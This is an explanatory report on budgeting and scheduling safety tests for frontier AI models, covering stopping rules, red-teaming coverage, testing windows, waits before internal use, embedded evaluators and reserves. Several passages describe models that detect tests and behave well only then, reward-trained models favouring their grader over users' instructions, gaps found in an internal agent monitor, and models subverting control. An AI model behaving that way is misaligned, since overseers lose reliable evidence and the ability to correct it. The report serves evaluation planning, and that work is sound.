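Suppose a developer estimates a 10% chance that people will misuse a model and cause $50 million of damage. The expected loss is $5 million, so the ceiling on spending is $1.84 million. If every $500,000 of safeguards and testing halves the remaining risk, the developer should spend about $1.4 million, which cuts the chance to 1.4%. If halving the risk costs $2 million, it should spend $1.6 million and accept a 5.8% chance. If halving the risk costs $5 million, it should spend nothing, because even the first dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss.

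So 37% is a ceiling and shouldn't be treated as a target. The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the developer in the example would bear only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $500,000, and it wouldn't find even the most effective safeguards worth buying. The people who would bear the rest would disagree, which is a good reason not to leave the calculation to the developer alone.

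The model assumes that the company makes one decision, knows L and v, cares only about averages, and gets less protection from each additional dollar. Gordon and Loeb explicitly left out catastrophic losses. They also left open whether 37% was a universal limit. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that it was not, with a case in which the best amount to spend was 50% of the expected loss. He also showed that slightly looser assumptions allow nearly 100%. Kjell Hausken found that the limit can also be exceeded when early spending achieves little and later spending achieves a lot.

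Safeguards can easily work like that. Suppose an identity check for customers costs $4 million and does nothing until it is complete, but then removes the whole $5 million expected loss. It's worth building even though it costs 80% of the expected loss. Yuliy Baryshnikov later proved that the 37% ceiling holds if each extra dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same percentage as the dollar before it, or by a smaller one. An all-or-nothing access rule like the identity check doesn't meet that condition, though a filter that engineers improve gradually may.

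Another problem with applying the model to evaluations is that a test, unlike a lock, reduces harm only if somebody acts on the result.

### Matching the attacker's skill, money and time

A planner who can't estimate the probability of an attack can still describe the attacker. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) argues that evaluators often leave this description vague and should settle it before testing begins, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial. Zhang's profile covers the attacker's technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money, and available time.

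The profile determines what kind of test to buy. The laboratory trial of 153 novices described earlier gives evidence about what people with little training can do in eight weeks. A funder worried about a team of trained biologists would need trained biologists as participants, and one worried about well-funded hackers would need skilled red-teamers with a large compute budget.

The number of attempts an attacker can make grows roughly in proportion to their budget. An attacker with $20,000 who pays $200 per attempt gets 100 attempts. If each has a 1% chance of success, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A tester who stops after ten attempts has a 10% chance of finding the problem. A 95% chance requires about 300 attempts, which cost $60,000. Testers who want to be confident of finding what an attacker would probably find may therefore have to spend about three times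 as much as the attacker.

Time is harder to match, since an attacker may have years and a tester has weeks. Testers can partly make up for this by working in larger teams or switching off filters that a real attacker would have to defeat. But testers cannot imitate some attackers. Zhang cites Anthropic's admission that, after extensive tests of Claude Opus 4.6, it could not confidently rule out that the model would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

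Zhang is most concerned about models with published weights, because attackers can retrain them to remove their safeguards. Testers of such a model should include retraining in the tests and assume the most capable attacker they consider plausible at any point in the model's life. If the company runs the model on its own computers, testers may reasonably start by assuming a less capable attacker, because the company can tighten access later.

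### What a test is worth

A test is worth the chance that it will change a decision, multiplied by how much better the new decision would be. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of containing a serious flaw that would cause $100 million of harm after release. Delaying the release to search for the flaw and fix it would cost $10 million. Without a test, the company should release, because the expected harm of $5 million is less than the cost of the delay.

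Suppose a test catches the flaw 60% of the time and gives a false alarm on 10% of sound models. Catching the flaw saves $90 million, so the expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.6 × $90 million, or $2.7 million. The expected cost of false alarms is 0.95 × 0.1 × $10 million, or $950,000. The test is therefore worth $1.75 million, nearly six times the evaluation's $301,000 price.

If the result is clean, the chance of a flaw falls from 5% to 2.3%. A second test of the same quality, with independent errors, would then be worth about $257,000, because it would catch fewer flaws than the first but raise nearly as many false alarms. It would cost $301,000, so one test is enough in this example. The answer would change if the harm were larger or if the second test looked for something the first had missed.

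All of this assumes that the company acts on what it learns. The best public evidence on that is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which examined 449 reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations from March 2023 to August 2026. It identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding.

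If companies acted on only the other 14%, the test in the example would be worth $245,000 instead of $1.75 million, which is less than it costs. The true response rate is probably higher, because a company may fix a flaw without announcing the fix or without crediting the people who found the flaw. The study also covered only outside evaluations, and a company may respond more readily to its own staff.

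Outside findings can also change other people's decisions. The Belfer Center's researchers found policy effects from 40 of 211 findings, but only one involved binding action. A funder could get more from a test by securing the response beforehand. For instance, the developer could agree in writing who will answer a serious finding, by what date, and who will check the fix. In the example, raising the chance of a response from 14% to 28% adds as much value as paying for a second set of findings that the company would treat the same way, and it probably costs less.

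A planner should also ask what the company will do if a test finds no problems. Zhang quotes testimony to the Canadian House of Commons in which David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, said that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If the company would release the model whatever the test finds, the test has no value for the release decision, though the result may still help engineers or be used to warn customers.

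### Stopping after a run without failures

For a failure that testers can count, statistics gives a simple stopping rule. Suppose a model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound, at 95% confidence, of about

p = 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, if 300 trials produce no failures, testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 1 in 100. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would cost $55,000 or $1.2 million at the two average prices per attempt given earlier. If testers see one failure, they need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same bound.

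Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how often the model is used. At a million uses a day, that rate allows 100 failures daily.

The trials have to be independent, and 300 runs of each of the same 100 tasks are not. A common correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of repeats per task and r is the correlation between them. If r is only 0.1, those 30,000 runs provide about as much information as 970 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 31 in 10,000. Correlations can be far higher than 0.1. In Arnal and colleagues' proof tasks, repeats of the same task almost always had the same outcome.

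The graders also have to notice the failures. If they catch 80% of them, the bound becomes 3.75/n.

Restarting the count after each fix can also produce a false pass. The team has to start again because the earlier trials were run on the old version. But if the fixes don't work and the real failure rate stays at 1 in 10,000, each run of 30,000 trials still has a 5% chance of passing, and a team that tries ten times has a 40% chance of passing at least once. Teams should report every attempt, including the failed ones.

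### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

Red-teamers usually do find failures, and want to know how many kinds they have missed. A method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking uses the findings that have come up only once. The estimated chance that the next finding will be of a new kind is

(kinds seen exactly once) / (total findings).

Suppose red-teamers record 200 successful attacks, sort them into 60 kinds, and find that 12 of the kinds came up exactly once. Dividing 12 by 200 gives an estimated 6% chance that the next successful attack will be a new kind, or about one in 17. If almost every successful attack is now of a known kind, the same team using the same methods will probably learn little from another week of testing.

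A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates how many kinds are missing. The estimate is the square of the number of kinds seen once, divided by twice the number seen exactly twice. If twelve kinds came up once and eight came up twice, the estimate is 144/16, so at least nine kinds are probably still missing.

Both estimates depend on how people sort the attacks. The search will look barely begun if they count every change of wording as a new kind of attack, and finished if they group together everything that gets past a filter. It will also look more complete than it is if team members copy one another's best attacks. Neither formula accounts for severity, so even if only one kind of attack is missing, it could be the most severe.

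A planner can make the estimate more useful by defining the categories of problems in advance and bringing in a second team with different methods. If the second team finds new kinds of problems at a much higher rate, the first team's low rate showed only that it had run out of ideas.

### Stopping when another day costs more than it saves

In 1979, Amrit Goel and Kazuhira Okumoto published a model of how testers find bugs in software, which they and others used to work out when to release it. The model assumes that the product starts with an expected a flaws, and that on average testers find a constant fraction b of the remaining flaws per day. By day T they have found

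a × (1 − e^(−bT)).

Let c1 be the cost of fixing a flaw before release, c2 the cost of dealing with it afterward, and c3 the cost of a day of testing. The total expected cost is

c1 × a(1 − e^(−bT)) + c2 × ae^(−bT) + c3 × T.

An extra day finds about abe^(−bT) flaws and saves c2 − c1 on each. Testing should stop when that saving equals the cost of the day, so that ab(c2 − c1)e^(−bT) = c3. Solving for T gives

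T* = (1/b) × ln(ab(c2 − c1)/c3).

In an invented example, a model has 100 flaws, and testers find 5% of the remaining flaws each day. A flaw costs $1,000 to fix before release and $20,000 after, and a day of testing costs $20,000. On the first day, testers find about five flaws, which saves $95,000 in repairs. The formula puts the best time to stop at 20 × ln(4.75), or about 31 days. By then, testers are finding about one flaw a day, which saves just enough to pay for the day's testing. They have fixed about 79 flaws, and 21 remain. The total cost is about $1.1 million, compared with $2 million for releasing the model untested.

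Now suppose a new checkpoint arrives on day 20 and adds 40 flaws. About 37 of the original flaws remain, so the total is about 77. Testing should continue until only 21 are left, which takes another 26 days and moves the end to about day 46. The extra 15 days cost about $294,000. This assumes that all the earlier fixes carry over to the new checkpoint, and the delay would be longer if some didn't.

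Frequent checkpoints cause a worse problem. If a new one arrives every 20 days and always adds 40 flaws, the number remaining falls to about 23 just before each new checkpoint and then jumps to 63. It never gets down to 21, so a team following the formula would never stop testing. To end testing, someone has to freeze the model, make the updates smaller, or accept more flaws at release.

The inputs are guesses at first, and their effects differ a lot:

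| Change to the example | Best length of testing |
|---|---|
| None | 31 days |
| Testers find 3% of flaws a day, not 5% | 35 days |
| Testers find 10% a day | 23 days |
| The model starts with 200 flaws | 45 days |
| A flaw costs $200,000 after release | 78 days |

A team can estimate a and b by plotting the total number of flaws it has found against the days spent testing. In the first week or two, many curves fit the plot about equally well, so it makes sense to recalculate the date as findings come in. The cost of a flaw after release has the largest effect in the table, and it can't be estimated from a testing log.

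### Where these rules fail

Goel and Okumoto's model assigns every flaw the same average cost, which makes little sense if one of them could kill thousands of people. If a planner sets the cost of a flaw after release at $10 billion, the formula gives about 295 days of testing and leaves a 1 in 25,000 chance of a disaster. The remaining expected loss is $400,000, the same as for the 21 minor flaws in the original example, but few people would find the two equally acceptable.

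The 295-day figure also depends on testers finding 5% of the remaining flaws every day until almost none are left. But they find the easy ones first, so their progress slows. A planner couldn't confirm from a testing log that the rate holds all the way down to 1 in 25,000. For losses on this scale, a planner needs a maximum acceptable probability, safeguards that work even if the tests missed something, and the option of not releasing the model.

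The rule of three's bound on the failure rate also assumes inputs like those in the test, but an attacker looks for inputs that make the model fail. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past a filter, an attacker who uses software to send 30,000 varied prompts has a 95% chance of finding one. After the attacker posts it online, other people can use it every time. A low average failure rate is useful evidence about ordinary customers' accidents, but with a determined attacker it mainly indicates how long the first success might take.

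When engineers block the attacks that testers have found, attackers adapt by switching to other methods, and testers who seemed to have found almost every kind of failure can start finding new ones again. Red-teaming should therefore continue after the filter changes, and some of the budget should go to people who know how the new version works.

Models that recognize tests undermine all of these rules. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, and it detects 90% of them. Then only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials are evidence about its behavior in real use, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If it detects every test, the trials give no bound on its failure rate when it thinks nobody is testing it. The curve of new findings would also flatten, and the release formula would give an early date, even though the model's worst flaws remained.

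More trials of the same kind don't help if a model behaves differently in tests than in real work. The money is better spent on making the tests harder to tell from real work, checking whether the model's behavior changes when there are signs that it is being tested, and monitoring it after release.

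## Scheduling tests across training, internal use and release

A team has to decide when to start a round of testing, which version of the model to test, and how others may use that version during testing. Until recently, outside evaluators often got the final checkpoint shortly before release. By then, the developer's staff may have been using the model for weeks or months, and a serious finding could delay the launch.

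### Four points at which to test

| When | What a test can catch | Delay | What carries over to the next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| During training | Harmful abilities and habits as they develop | None, if training continues while testers use a copy | Tasks, scaffold and most dangerous abilities found |
| Before internal use | Sabotage by the model, misuse by staff, gaps in monitoring | Staff wait for a better tool | Findings about monitoring and access rules |
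| Before release | Misuse by customers, weak filters | Lost sales | Filter tests, if the filter and the model's behavior stay much the same |
| After release | New attacks, tools and uses | None, but any harm may already have begun | Attacks to try on the next model |

A test result showing that a model has a dangerous capability usually stays useful for longer than one showing that it doesn't. If a checkpoint can already guide a novice through a dangerous procedure, later checkpoints probably can too, so engineers can start building a filter for those requests immediately. A negative result may be out of date after two more months of training, because the model may have gained the capability by then.

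Test results about a model's tendencies, whether reassuring or worrying, are harder to apply to later versions of the model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favored their grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning (training by reward) went on. A reassuring result early in that training would have been poor evidence about the model at the end.

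The case for testing before internal use is that a model can cause harm before customers have access to it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that staff could misuse a model, that a model with unintended goals could do damage inside the company, and that thieves could steal the weights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities that was available inside the company for at least six weeks before the public announcement. At the current rate, the time horizon grows by about 30% in six weeks.

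Testing just before release is still necessary because the filters, tools and permissions that customers will have may not exist earlier. According to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), outside testers who get access only after release have to test the commercial product, whose safeguards can hide what the model is able to do and whose usage limits may stop them from running enough trials.

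### What should start a round

Testing at fixed intervals is the easiest rule to check, because it is clear when a test is due. But capabilities can jump between tests. A six-month schedule could have missed the jump from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6.

Early company policies also scheduled tests by effective compute, which accounts for both the amount of computing used in training and improvements in training methods. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's 2024 framework at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a round of tests would be due about every 3.6 months under OpenAI's rule, 7.2 months under Anthropic's and 9.3 months under Google DeepMind's.

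Raw compute would be a poor substitute for measured ability in deciding when to test. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain why Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before. Under a rule based on raw compute, Anthropic would have tested no more often than before while its models improved about twice as much between tests. Effective compute would reflect the faster improvement, but someone has to estimate it, probably from the same benchmark scores that a rule based on measured ability would use.

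A rule that triggers a full round of tests when measured ability rises enough is closest to what a planner cares about. It needs a test that is cheap enough to run on every checkpoint and isn't saturated. Developers should compare each checkpoint with the last model that had a full round, not with the previous checkpoint, because small gains compound. Ten successive improvements of 10% add up to a 2.6-fold gain, though no single one looks large.

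None of these rules covers a model that stays the same while its surroundings change. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) suggests testing again when a developer connects a model to web search or other software, increases the amount of text it can take in, or lets customers fine-tune it. It would also test again when outsiders publish something that helps users get more out of the model, such as new software for running agents. The developer doesn't control when outsiders publish these things, so somebody has to watch for them.

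A planner can combine the four rules by starting a light check whenever any one of them applies. Whether to run the full round can then depend on the result, unless customers are about to get new tools or permissions. In that case, a good score on the old set-up shouldn't cancel the full test of the new one.

### What companies and laws require

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, required tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to account for better tools and elicitation. The October 2024 version kept the fourfold threshold but let six months of such improvements accumulate before requiring new tests. The third version, from February 2026, set a fixed interval for risk reports instead of tests, requiring one every three to six months.

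Regular reports are useful to outsiders, but the evidence in them can be much older than their publication date. Anthropic's August 2026 report covered the models it had on July 15. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on November 5, 113 days after July 15, which is about how long the time horizon takes to double. Anthropic may have heard METR's view before the public did.

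The other main rules differ in what sets off an assessment. The versions are dated because companies revise them often.

| Rule | What calls for an assessment or report |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | A new frontier model for release; an internal agent that substantially advances the frontier; a significant change in how people can use an existing model |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | The first release of a new frontier model; a later version with meaningful new abilities; large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research |
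| EU Code of Practice (July 2025) | A full assessment before the model goes on the EU market; lighter tests at points the company defines; an updated report at least every six months on its most capable models, with some exceptions |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A public report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; a summary of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses |

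OpenAI and Google DeepMind dropped their compute multiples from these later versions. The new criteria may fit the risk better, but they use words like "substantially" and "meaningful", so the company decides whether a test is due. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The paper also found that some revisions had weakened earlier commitments without a clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell such weakening from sensible adaptation unless companies explain their changes.

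SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation by a company of its own framework. In the last section's invented example, delaying a release cost $10 million. Paying the fine would be cheaper than waiting, so the law depends heavily on companies caring about their reputations.

Among these rules, only the EU Code specifies a length of time for testing. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation of published testing periods, quotes the Code's statement that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, uses the same figure for substantially new systems.

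### How long testers get

Twenty business days is four weeks. Testers have had much more than that, and much less.

| Subject | Testers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI's testers | Six months |
| o3 (April 2025) | Some of OpenAI's testers | Days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Four weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Apollo Research and UK AISI | Under a week |
| Anthropic's pace of research (autumn 2026) | METR | 11 weeks |
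| OpenAI's development process (from November 2026) | Apollo Research | Four months planned |

The figures for GPT-4 and o3 come from *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, 2025), which relied on people familiar with the testing. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. With the same people and methods, a 20-day test would have ended about 40 days before that discovery.

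OpenAI replied that it had shortened its evaluations by making them more efficient, partly by automating tests. That is a reasonable answer for existing tests, since a program can run a thousand tasks overnight. It's less convincing for devising new tests, which are the most likely source of a finding two months into the work. Automating the runs alone would also save little time in a round like METR's.

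Testing time did not keep shrinking after o3. METR got access to GPT-5 on July 10, 2025, four weeks before its release, tested it for three weeks, and shared preliminary results on August 1, which left OpenAI six days to act on them before launch. An evaluation window has to include time for the developer to respond. If a fix takes two weeks to build and one to retest, four weeks of access leaves one week to find the problem.

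Outside testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. In their survey of practice, access before release ranges from none to more than 20 business days. Longer windows let evaluators design tests for the particular model, fix faults and repeat runs, which reduces both false alarms and missed dangers. They also take more of employees' time to support the evaluators, and can also delay the release. *Evaluation Awareness*, a briefing from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that evaluators such as Apollo Research, METR and the US government's testing center still lack the time and access for rigorous work.

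The two longest recent entries in the table aren't pre-release tests of a single model, so they don't show that companies have gone back to giving testers months before a launch. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work at Anthropic ran from August 12 to October 29. METR's staff, working the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use.

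### Fixed waits before internal use

A developer can guarantee time for safety testing by barring all other uses of a model until a set period has passed. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (posting as annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer file a hash of each checkpoint with an auditor. The hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights and changes if they do. For a set number of days, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. Wang expects stronger models to need more time because problems with groups of agents, long tasks or memory are slow to appear.

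Training could continue during the wait. Wang argues that if it had to stop, developers would have a reason to test fewer checkpoints, and better training methods would accumulate unused and could produce a larger jump in capabilities later. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named checkpoint, such as a patched model needed to counter another model already causing damage.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a longer wait for fewer models. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his plan, which would bar the use of a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a period that a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and may lengthen it over time, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed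 limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Ten days may not be enough for a METR-style round of testing. Fourteen is enough if little goes wrong, and 60 to 90 would allow full red-teaming and some repairs. But the developer's researchers have to work with an older model while they wait. If the newest checkpoint keeps improving at the current rate, its time horizon will be about 1.1 times that of the best model researchers may use under a 14-day wait, 1.5 times under a 60-day wait and 1.8 times under a 90-day wait.

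That handicap slows research, as Amodei intends. Two groups estimated the size of the slowdown using the same computer model of AI progress, from the AI Futures Project.

| Wait | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | | | 126 days later |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | |

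The last column comes from Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026), and the others are Lifland's medians. Gould and Bostock say the effect is modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. The two sets of figures are consistent, but both come from the same model, so any mistake in it would affect both. Lifland also makes what he calls a generous assumption, that the wait applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027, while Amodei's proposal covers only significant ones.

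The stage at which a company delays its work can matter more than the length of the delay. Anthropic also announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model in November. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes this as a delay to the release, which Amodei may extend if safety and security progress is unsatisfactory by January. Lifland describes it as a delay to a pretraining run, the first and largest stage of training, and estimates that it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continues. That is far less than the estimated effect of the 14-day wait if Anthropic kept to that wait throughout. Six weeks may still be very useful to the engineers building safeguards.

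*Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, argues that a gap between internal and public models reduces transparency and intensifies the race between companies. Brinton would restrict developers to publicly released models for their own research. This rule would be easy to check, but it would give developers a reason to release models sooner, perhaps before their filters were ready.

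### Which checkpoint to count

Every waiting rule gives the developer some reason to choose checkpoints carefully. If the wait began with the first checkpoint of a new model, the developer could submit a weak early version, wait, and then use a much stronger one. Wang's hash prevents this because further training changes the weights, and therefore the hash, which starts a new wait.

But it doesn't prevent a steady stream of submissions. A company could submit a new internal model every week, and after the first wait, a new one would become available each week. With a 90-day wait, about thirteen checkpoints would be in testing at once. Giving each a repeat round of the hypothetical evaluation, at $53,000, would cost about $2.8 million a year. A developer would be tempted to test one checkpoint thoroughly and treat the rest as similar enough. That may be sensible when testing what a model can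 do, but less so when testing how it tends to behave, which can change within one training run.

Wang's rule and Amodei's both apply only above a capability threshold, so a company could try to stay under it by making a series of small improvements. Wang's rule partly addresses this by comparing each model with the last one to complete its wait, and by penalizing a developer that says a model is exempt and later finds that it isn't. Somebody still has to measure the gain, and the company may be the only one with access to the model at that point.

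A hash also identifies only the model's weights. A developer could complete the waiting period with a model that has few tools, then connect it to more computers or let it run unattended for a week without changing the hash. To prevent this, an auditor would need to record the permitted tools and supervision as well, and require a new test when either changed.

### Competition

A company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up. To address this, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, relies partly on legislation that would bind every frontier developer in the United States, and partly on a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a safer practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. In one recent example, Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then made a similar pledge. A 14-day wait would hold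 back a competitor's research more than hosting evaluators would, so this example is weak evidence that other companies will copy the wait.

Foreign competition is harder to deal with. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, much longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei on the narrower point that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. These views are compatible, since a delay of two weeks, or even three months, might fit within the lead, while the years Lifland wants would not.

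The dispute matters less for a safety budget than for policy, because a planner can use a short wait to make sure testing happens before internal use, even if the wait barely slows AI progress. But a voluntary wait may not last, so it would be safer to have testers, tasks and accounts ready on the first day than to assume a later extension will make up for a slow start.

### Evaluators inside the company

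Instead of reserving a block of days, a company can have outside evaluators present all the time. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught some recent incidents, because the problems arose much earlier in development. A model might undermine its overseers during internal use, or by corrupting its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every agent, and testing the model alone cannot reveal gaps in those procedures.

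METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents, according to Bot Mutiny. Testers with access only to a finished model could not have found them. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR hasn't verified this.

Embedded evaluators may also help when models recognize tests, since they can examine what a model did during ordinary work. Apollo's four-month pilot at OpenAI will study whether training rewards attempts to subvert control, whether tests can provoke such attempts, whether they happen in internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal them.

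Apollo would do some of the work it recommends, so the costs deserve a close look. At $150 an hour and 40 hours a week, METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic represent about $165,000 of labor. METR took no payment from Anthropic, so someone else had to cover that labor. Apollo's pilot would cost about $620,000 if all six team members worked on it full-time. That is much more than another round of the hypothetical evaluation would cost, but the work need not delay the model.

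If testers are present throughout development, it is harder for a company to show them only its most flattering checkpoint. But the company can still limit what they see. Lorica notes that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models when it assessed the company. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capability and safety work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could share its main conclusions freely.

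Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. Competition also complicates embedding, because, as Charnock and colleagues point out, an evaluator who works at several companies could carry useful knowledge between them, even by accident. But evaluators who work at only one company can't compare it with others. Apollo Research argues that no single company has much commercial reason to develop expertise in detecting deceptive models, while specialists who serve several developers can build it up.

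Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's arrangement also falls short of the original promise. Altman had pledged employee-like access, but the agreements OpenAI signed with four outside assessors in November don't provide it. Mowshowitz still welcomes them as a credible start. The right to explain the limits of the work, which OpenAI has granted Apollo, is therefore worth negotiating for. Without it, readers could mistake a narrow assessment for a general one.

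The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks companies to embed evaluators from several organizations, give them full editorial control, and make no payment that depends on the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings don't affect decisions. A waiting period before internal use could help the findings affect decisions, because managers would learn of a serious problem before staff started to rely on the model. Without a waiting period, evaluators might find the problem at the same time but have to persuade a whole company to give up a tool it was already using.

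### What a full schedule might cost

Repeat tests can cost much less than the first, because most of the hypothetical evaluation's $301,000 goes to tasks and human baselines that the team can reuse. A light check with one scaffold and one attempt at each of the 50 tasks would cost about $7,000 if the set-up still works.

Suppose a team trains a model for four months and then keeps it in service for a year. The team runs a light check each month during training, a full round before internal use, another before release, and a light check every two months afterward. The ten light checks cost about $69,000 and the two full rounds $107,000. With $248,000 for tasks and baselines, the total is about $424,000, or 41% more than testing once. This excludes red-teaming and tests of the filters.

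The light checks let the team run a full round earlier if the model's ability jumps, or notice when the tasks are becoming too easy. The schedule also needs to leave time for engineers to fix any problems found in the two full rounds.

The weakest assumption is that one set of tasks will last 16 months. METR's expanded suite became unreliable for the strongest models after 99 days. Replacing the hypothetical suite once would cost another $248,000, more than all twelve rounds of testing combined.

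## Holding money back and revising the plan

A team can be fairly sure that its test suite will become outdated, but not when. It may also face an unscheduled release or a kind of failure that nobody thought to test for. If it assigned every dollar in January, it can pay for the new work only by canceling work it has already promised.

### Dividing the budget

A planner can divide the year's money into four parts. The first pays for standing capacity, which is the staff, tools and compute that the team keeps ready whether or not a model is due. The second pays for planned rounds of tests on models the team expects. The third pays for new tasks to replace saturated ones, and the fourth is a reserve for work that nobody can specify yet.

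The hypothetical budget below assigns an amount to each part. The cost of a round includes only what the permanent staff can't provide, such as model runs, outside experts and extra red-teamers.

| Part | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Standing capacity | | $5.0 million |
| Planned rounds | 4 × $0.6 million | $2.4 million |
| New tests | | $1.0 million |
| Reserve | 25% of the lines above | $2.1 million |
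| Total | | $10.5 million |

At $150 an hour, the $5 million would pay for 12 full-time people and leave $1.4 million for equipment and computing. The $1 million for new tests would buy about four suites like the hypothetical one with 50 eight-hour tasks, or fewer if the tasks were longer.

Standing capacity takes nearly half the total because model releases are unevenly spaced. METR (2026) published a summary of its Claude Mythos 5.1 tests on September 1, one for Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and one for Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. A team expecting one round of testing a quarter would have faced three in ten weeks. METR's observations on Mythos 5.2 are dated September 23, the day after it published the Opus 5.5 summary, so the work on the two models probably overlapped.

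Cash wouldn't have helped much at that point, since nobody can recruit and train an evaluator in two weeks. Part of the reserve should therefore be staff time. If 12 people each keep a tenth of their hours free, the team has 2,400 hours in reserve, worth $360,000.

### Estimating from the record of similar projects

The 25% in the example is a guess. Reference-class forecasting is a more disciplined way to size a reserve. It grew out of work in the 1970s by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They argued that people should start from how similar projects turned out, because people forecast too optimistically when they reason only from the details of their own project.

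The planner first picks a class of finished projects, broad enough to give a decent sample but narrow enough to be comparable. For each project, the planner divides the actual cost by the estimate, and sorts the ratios from lowest to highest. A sponsor who accepts a one-in-ten chance of running out of money multiplies the new estimate by the ratio that only a tenth of the projects exceeded. The planner should then adjust the result only on hard evidence that the new project differs from the class.

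The IT projects that Flyvbjerg and colleagues studied, with their heavy tail of extreme overruns, would give these budgets for one $0.6 million round:

| Accepted chance of running out | Ratio to the estimate | Budget for the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1.0 | $0.6 million |
| 1 in 10 | 2.1 | $1.3 million |
| 1 in 20 | 3.6 | $2.2 million |

Reducing the risk for a single round to 1 in 20 would take a $1.6 million reserve. Four rounds can share that reserve, but only if they don't all run over budget in the same year.

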